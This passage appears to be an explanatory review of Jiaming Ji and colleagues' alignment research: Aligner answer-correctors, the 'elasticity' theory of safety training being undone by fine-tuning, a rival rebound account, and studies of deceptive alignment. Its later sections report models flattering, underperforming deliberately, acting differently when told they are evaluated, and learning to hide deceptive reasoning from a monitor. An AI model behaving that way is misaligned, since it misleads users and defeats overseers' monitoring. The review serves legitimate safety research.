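where E is the average over the dataset. The quantity is large when the corrector gives the right correction a low probability, so reducing it makes the corrector imitate the examples more closely. This is ordinary fine-tuning with the original answer as an extra input, and it involves no reward model or reinforcement learning.

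The paper also shows how this objective relates to the combined system. Let π(y_o | x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y_o, and π′(y_c | x) the probability that the two models together end up with y_c. There may be several routes to y_c, through different original answers, so the total is at least as large as the probability of any one route:

π′(y_c | x) ≥ μ(y_c | y_o, x) × π(y_o | x)

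In a hypothetical example, the original model gives a certain bad answer 20 per cent of the time, and the corrector turns it into the good answer half the time. The combined system gives the good answer at least 10 per cent of the time. If training raises the corrector's success rate to 80 per cent, the minimum rises to 16 per cent. The original model's term in the formula is fixed, so the team can train the corrector without access to that model. The result does not guarantee safety, because the quality of y_c depends on who wrote it.

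Ji and colleagues argue that correcting an answer takes less ability than writing one, because the original model has already supplied the facts and structure and a small corrector can focus on what to change. To encourage this, they first trained the corrector to copy, using examples in which the "correction" was identical to the original answer, and then trained it to edit. This copying stage improved the final results.

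Ji and his coauthors also examined Aligner's internal activity and found a pattern associated with how much it changed an answer. Strengthening or weakening this pattern shifted the output between a near copy of the original answer and a heavy rewrite. The network's early layers seemed to determine how much to correct, and the later layers to make the correction.

### What the 2024 tests found

The team trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested each on 11 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The table shows how much the 7-billion-parameter corrector, Aligner-7B, improved on the models' original answers. The helpfulness and harmlessness figures are averages over two sets of safety questions, and the truthfulness figures come from a separate test.

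| Original model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +17.5% | +26.9% | −1.2% |
| Claude 2 | +63.9% | +36.2% | +2.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | +36.6% | +58.9% | +11.8% |
| Beaver-7B (trained with Safe RLHF) | +15.4% | +9.0% | +10.3% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | −0.7% | +3.3% | +9.1% |
| Average of all 11 models | +21.9% | +23.8% | +4.0% |

The paper's summary gives a much larger average gain in helpfulness, 68.9 per cent. That figure matches the average of the gains on two other tests, one of empathy in conversation (82.5 per cent) and one of reasoning, based on summaries of dialogues (55.2 per cent). The 21.9 per cent in the table is better to compare with the gain in harmlessness, since both come from the same questions.

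Aligner's gains partly support the idea that correcting an answer is easier than writing one. Aligner-7B greatly improved the tone of answers, even GPT-4's, but it improved GPT-4's reasoning only slightly (6.2 per cent) and made its answers slightly less truthful. A small model can apparently make an answer kinder or more cautious without being able to check whether it is true. Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, gained most in harmlessness, while Llama 2 70B Chat, which had extensive safety training, gained almost nothing.

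An alternative that needs no second model is to have a model criticise and revise its own answer. With GPT-4, self-criticism improved helpfulness by 26.6 per cent, more than Aligner-7B did, but harmlessness by only 15.3 per cent. For the three smaller models compared, Aligner-7B improved both measures more than self-criticism did. The advantage of a separate corrector therefore seems greatest when the original model is poor at criticising its own answers.

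GPT-4 also helped to make the training data. The team collected open models' answers to about 27,000 questions, then had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and human annotators revise them according to written principles. When Aligner-7B improves an answer by GPT-4, it may be partly reproducing the kind of correction GPT-4 makes. This weakens the claim, prominent in the preprint's original title, that a weak model can correct a strong one. Aligner also learns any errors or biases in the revisions and applies them to every model whose answers it corrects.

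### Costs and successors

Aligner saves resources mainly in training. The team estimates that RLHF on a 70-billion-parameter model takes 22.5 times the resources needed to train Aligner-7B, and the corrector can then serve other models without further training. This saving is partly offset by the extra compute needed to answer each question, because every question passes through two models. The safety gains also last only as long as the corrector stays in place, since the original model is unchanged.

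The corrector also makes the user wait longer for the first word, because it needs the whole original answer before it can begin. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) points out this delay. It also uses a small separate module, but that module adjusts the probabilities of words directly.

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) deals with the delay by correcting one sentence at a time. The original model writes a sentence, which the corrector either copies or rewrites. The original model then continues from the corrected text, and the two alternate until the answer is complete. This also makes more use of the larger original model's knowledge, because correcting an early step in a calculation can help it get the remaining steps right.

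A corrector with 2 billion parameters improved the harmlessness of Llama 2 70B Chat by 36 per cent, far more than Aligner-7B had in the earlier tests. The gain in helpfulness is less certain because the paper reports 41.2 per cent in the summary and 76.1 per cent in the results. In mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter corrector raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B by 3.5 per cent. A corrector as large as the original model did little better after 15 rounds, which suggests that most of the ability came from the original model.

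After many rounds of correction, the answers became wordy and less helpful, though they kept getting safer. GPT-4 judged the answers and had also written some of the training corrections, so the scores may be biased towards its own style.

*Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios* applies the same design to medicine, where developers often can't retrain a closed model and may damage an open model's reasoning by retraining it. According to the paper, models make subtle medical errors that even experts find hard to detect. Such errors make a corrector useful but also hard to train, because someone has to notice them before writing the corrections.

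Ji was also first author of *Align Anything* (2024), which extended training on human preferences from text to images, sound and video. It uses feedback in words, which can include what is wrong with an answer as well as which answer is better.

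## Why do Ji and co-authors say that language models resist alignment?

Aligner leaves the original model unchanged, so it avoids the problem that fine-tuning is easily undone. By 2024 several teams had found that a little further training could undo a chatbot's safety training, even when the new data contained nothing harmful. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues argued that this happens because developers use far more text for pre-training than for fine-tuning, so further training tends to move a model back towards the behaviour it learned in pre-training. They called this tendency elasticity.

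Ji and colleagues presented an early version of the paper at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. The final version won one of the four best paper awards at ACL 2025 in Vienna. Ji is listed first among the authors who contributed equally.

Elasticity consists of resistance and rebound. Resistance is the tendency of a pre-trained model to keep its original behaviour, which makes training it towards a new behaviour harder than training it back. Rebound is the quick return of an aligned model towards its earlier behaviour when someone trains it in the opposite direction, for example on unsafe answers after safe ones. The more alignment training the model has had, the faster it returns. "Resist" is a metaphor, and Ji and colleagues do not suggest that a model has aims of its own or knows it is being trained.

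### Prediction as compression

The theoretical part of the paper rests on an equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, can use those probabilities to store a text so that a word with probability p takes up −log₂ p bits. A word that the model rated at 1/2 costs one bit, and a word it rated at 1/8 costs three. The whole text then takes

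L = −Σ log₂ p(next word | words so far)

Training a model to predict text minimises this same sum, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. A shorter code for a dataset therefore means that the model fits the data better.

Ji and colleagues arrange all the sequences in a dataset as a branching tree and cut it off at a depth that depends on the model's number of parameters. When a model trains on several datasets together, each branch's probability is its average across the datasets, weighted by their size.

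Their main result, Theorem 4.2, concerns a pre-training dataset D₁, an alignment dataset D₂ and a small further dataset D₃. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is small. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the code lengths of D₁ and D₂, minus a fixed baseline. According to the theorem,

dγ₂/dl = Θ(−k · dγ₁/dl), with dγ₁/dl < 0 and dγ₂/dl > 0

where Θ means "equal up to constant factors". In words, as the further dataset grows, the model fits the pre-training data better and the alignment data worse, and the fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast.

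In an invented example with 10 trillion words of pre-training data and 100 million words of alignment data, k = 100,000. If a little further data improves the fit to the pre-training data by a millionth of a bit per word, the fit to the alignment data worsens by about a tenth of a bit per word. Each change totals about 10 million bits. They offset each other because the model's probabilities were already the best compromise for the two datasets together, and a small step away from an optimum leaves the combined fit almost unchanged. The change per word is much larger for the alignment data because it is spread over far fewer words.

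Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness and the change in fit to how far a spring stretches. The same force acts on each spring, so a stiffer spring stretches less. If one spring stretches by a metre, another that is 100,000 times as stiff stretches by a hundredth of a millimetre.

### An error in the proof

The factor of k is correct, but the direction of the change is wrong. Let x₁ and x₂ be how common a phrase is in the pre-training and alignment data, relative to the average phrase. The proof replaces the average of x₁/(kx₁ + x₂) with 1/k because k is very large. This drops a term of about 1/k² times the average of x₂/x₁. The final result is also only about 1/k² in size, so the dropped term matters, and keeping it reverses both signs. Under the paper's assumptions, a small unrelated dataset therefore makes the fit to the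 pre-training data slightly worse and the fit to the alignment data better.

To check this with a small case, let k be 9, and let every phrase be either half as common as average or one and a half times as common, independently in each dataset. The average of x₁/(9x₁ + x₂) over the four equally likely combinations is 0.0976, whereas the code lengths would stay the same if it were 1/(k + 1), or 0.1. The code length of the pre-training data therefore rises at a rate of 0.0024 per unit of l, and that of the alignment data falls at 0.0214, nine times as fast. This happens because the pre-training data largely determine the model's predictions, which fit the alignment data badly. Unrelated data make those predictions a little more even, so they fit the alignment data better.

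The 2024 preprint normalised the code lengths differently and had a different pair of signs, with both fits getting worse. So the theorem explains why a small dataset is more exposed to change than a large one, but it doesn't show that further training pulls a model back towards pre-training.

Even with the right signs, it would describe an unusual kind of training, in which the model learns from all three datasets at once. Developers train in sequence, and the latest data can have much more influence than their volume suggests. It also treats the datasets as independent, but in the experiments the further data were the opposite of the alignment data. Ji and colleagues say their main theoretical limitation is another assumption, that the relative frequencies in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare.

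### Testing resistance

The team also tested resistance in experiments that do not depend on the proof. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, saving three snapshots of each during training. They collected answers from each snapshot, then trained earlier snapshots on later ones' answers and vice versa. The data came from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers; TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; and BeaverTails.

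Training backwards gave a lower loss, or prediction error, in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied widely. For Llama 3 on one Alpaca comparison, the loss was 0.2268 against 0.3229, but for the smaller Llama 2 on one TruthfulQA comparison, it was 0.1719 against 0.1721. On BeaverTails, five of the six differences for the Llama 2 models were below 0.01. The team gave no margins of error, so the consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than their size.

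Loss also depends on how predictable the text is. If the earlier snapshots wrote more predictable answers, training on those answers would give a lower loss without any resistance. A further test partly addresses this objection by using KL divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities differ. For the first two snapshots of Llama 2 7B, the divergence was 0.2796 going back and 0.4568 going forward.

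At a reviewer's suggestion, Ji and colleagues also considered whether ordinary transfer learning, in which training on one dataset helps a model learn a similar one, could explain the results. If so, the third snapshot's answers should be easier to learn starting from the second snapshot than from the first. The team wrote that their results on Alpaca did not support this. But across all three datasets, the second snapshot had the lower loss in seven of nine cases, and both exceptions were on Alpaca. The team rejected transfer learning too quickly, although it does not explain why going back was easier.

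### Testing rebound

To test rebound, the team used Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. They first trained copies of these models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, then on smaller amounts of the opposite kind. One task was writing positive or negative film reviews, and the other was answering questions safely or unsafely. Separate models, including the cost model from Safe RLHF, scored the results.

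The copies with the most positive or safe training started with the best scores and fell fastest. The fall then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as rebound giving way to resistance near the original behaviour. These copies also ended with the worst scores. A return to the original behaviour alone can't explain this, because it would bring all the copies to the same level.

In a separate measurement, Llama 2 7B moved further from its original probabilities after training on 10,000 safe examples than after 1,000, with a KL divergence of 0.27 instead of 0.21. Yet after the larger amount of training, it took 24 per cent fewer opposing examples to bring the model almost all the way back. For Gemma 2B the reduction was 35 per cent. This is close to what one would expect from the spring analogy, and it suggests that adding more of the same safety training may not make its effects last.

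The pattern also held on the film reviews when the team replaced ordinary fine-tuning in the second stage with four other methods, including PPO. Models that had first learned to write negative reviews also became more positive after the opposite training, and the increase was largest in those with the most negative training. The cause of rebound isn't specific to human values, and rebound could help developers repair a badly trained model.

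### Larger models and more pre-training

If elasticity grows with scale, it will be a bigger problem for the most capable models. Ji and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. During training on opposing data, the larger models' scores fell faster at first than the smaller models' scores, and more slowly afterwards.

They also used snapshots of TinyLlama, a small open model, which its developers had released from different points in pre-training. The effect was almost absent after 0.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), clear by 0.5 trillion, and stronger still up to 3 trillion. The team could not determine more precisely when it appeared because no snapshots between 0.1 and 0.5 trillion tokens were available.

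A simpler explanation that fits both trends is that larger and better-trained models usually learn more from each example, so they would respond faster to opposing data even if nothing were pulling them back. The reverse experiment doesn't rule this out, since larger models also changed faster there. A better control would be to train the same models on an unrelated new task and compare how quickly they learn it.

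None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, and all are now old. The team acknowledged that cost kept them from testing elasticity throughout pre-training and alignment. If developers now use much more data after pre-training than they did for Llama 2, k is smaller, and the theory would predict less elasticity.

The paper doesn't show that deep alignment would need as much computing as pre-training, though at least one summary of the ACL awards concluded that it might. Its theorem concerns amounts of data, and the alignment training in its experiments never approached that scale. Ji and colleagues propose keeping the amounts of data for different alignment goals similar, so that later training doesn't weaken the goal with the least data, and calculating how much new data a model can be trained on before it loses an earlier goal. They also suggest removing harmful material before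 pre-training, though they consider this expensive. The risk is high for open models, because anyone can train them further.

### A rival explanation

Later researchers have mostly extended the idea instead of repeating the original experiments. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies elasticity to individual training examples. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines whether the style of the data matters as well as its volume. Its tests include hiding the metaphors in the data used to realign a model and replacing metaphors of safety with metaphors of danger.

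Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) come closest to an independent test in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They also found that later fine-tuning reversed earlier alignment, in experiments on safety, text sentiment, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly more broadly. But they consider accounts such as elasticity too static, because these describe how a model's outputs shift but not how training produces the shift.

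Their own account splits the effect of fine-tuning into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current state. In the simplest case the rebound force is

−P · C₊ + (1 − P) · C₋

where P is the probability of an aligned answer, and C₊ and C₋ measure how narrowly the model's aligned and misaligned answers concentrate on a few words. With P = 0.9 and both concentrations at 0.5, the force is −0.40, a push away from alignment. With P = 0.1 it is +0.40, a push towards it. Training on uniform data narrows a model's answers and so strengthens the rebound. The size of the pre-training dataset does not appear in the formula at all.

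This is the main point of disagreement. Ji's team's explanation implies that the ratio of pre-training to alignment data should matter most, whereas Huang and colleagues' implies that alignment should last longer when the safety examples are varied than when they are equally numerous but repetitive. Huang and colleagues' experiments with more and less varied data were consistent with their prediction. They also found that a model that had lost its alignment relearned it faster than it had learned it at first. Alignment training evidently still has some effect on a model after its answers stop showing it, so "superficial" is too strong a word.

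### Watching a model's reasoning

A model whose good behaviour is shallow might also behave well only when it appears to be under test. Ji has worked on this problem, known as deceptive alignment, since 2025. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to catch deception early. In *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to assess, after reasoning but before answering, whether their reasoning is deceptive or unsafe and to explain why. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the example assessments, and human annotators corrected them.

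The team also built DeceptionBench, a set of 180 scenarios covering five kinds of deception, such as flattery and deliberate underperformance. Researchers ask the model a neutral question to learn its position, then put it in a situation that rewards a different answer. In an invented example, a model says a medicine is unsafe with alcohol and is then given the job of selling it. If the model repeats the warning in its reasoning but tells the customer not to worry, the case counts as deceptive.

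Self-monitoring cut the rate of such cases from 37.4 to 20.6 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 27.2 to 15.6 per cent for a Qwen model with 7 billion. The paper's headline figure of a 43.8 per cent reduction is the average of the two reductions. Both are measured against the original models, prompted to reason step by step. A version of the same Llama model that had already learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's R1 had a rate of 22.2 per cent without self-monitoring, which differs from 20.6 per cent by about three scenarios out of 180. The equivalent gap was wider for Qwen, at 24.6 against 15.6 per cent.

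The measure would also miss deception by a model that disguised its reasoning as well as its answer, because it counts a case as deceptive only when the written reasoning matches the model's original position and the answer does not.

That possibility is a serious concern when developers use written reasoning as a training signal. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a model penalised for reasoning openly about cheating could learn to hide its intent and keep cheating. They advised developers against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

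Ji and colleagues tested for this danger. They trained Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, to put helpfulness above everything else, and told it in each prompt whether it was being evaluated or was in real use. When the reward depended only on its answers, deceptive reasoning increased, and so did the gap between its behaviour in the two conditions. Adding a separate model to penalise deceptive reasoning made the reasoning look less deceptive, but the gap still widened, a sign that Gemma had learned to hide what it was doing. With self-monitoring, there was less deceptive reasoning and the gap stayed smaller.

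The gap is the more useful measure because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. It gives some reason to think that self-monitoring did not merely hide deception. But the method still lowers the reward when it detects deceptive reasoning, the kind of pressure Baker and colleagues warned against. The team updated the monitor only every 15 steps so that the model could not simply learn to approve of itself. Between updates the monitor was fixed, much like an external monitor. The test lasted 150 steps on one model. Ji and colleagues also concede that the method assumes a model aligned enough to diagnose itself accurately, which a deceptive model might not be. Their results answer the concern for a short experiment, but not for long training runs, in which a model has more opportunity to learn concealment.

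In November 2025 Ji and Boyuan Chen led a broader survey, *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji et al., 2025). *AI Deception* defines deception by its effects, so nobody has to prove that a model intended to mislead. A system deceives when its output gives someone a false belief, the person acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the system. The survey traces deception to incentives from training, sufficient ability, and circumstances such as weak supervision. It also covers ways to detect and reduce deception, including better-designed rewards, limits on access to tools, and independent audits.

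Parts of *AI Deception* go well beyond this evidence. The survey describes deception as inevitable once ability, incentive and trigger come together, and as impossible to remove without damaging a model's core intelligence. Ji's team measured a fall in deception in the two self-monitoring models, and although that test is too small to refute the survey's claim, it doesn't support the word "impossible". The survey also lists a deceptive goal that survives retraining as an open problem. Elasticity is one possible mechanism, because if a model learned to deceive early and from a lot of data, later training in honesty might not last.
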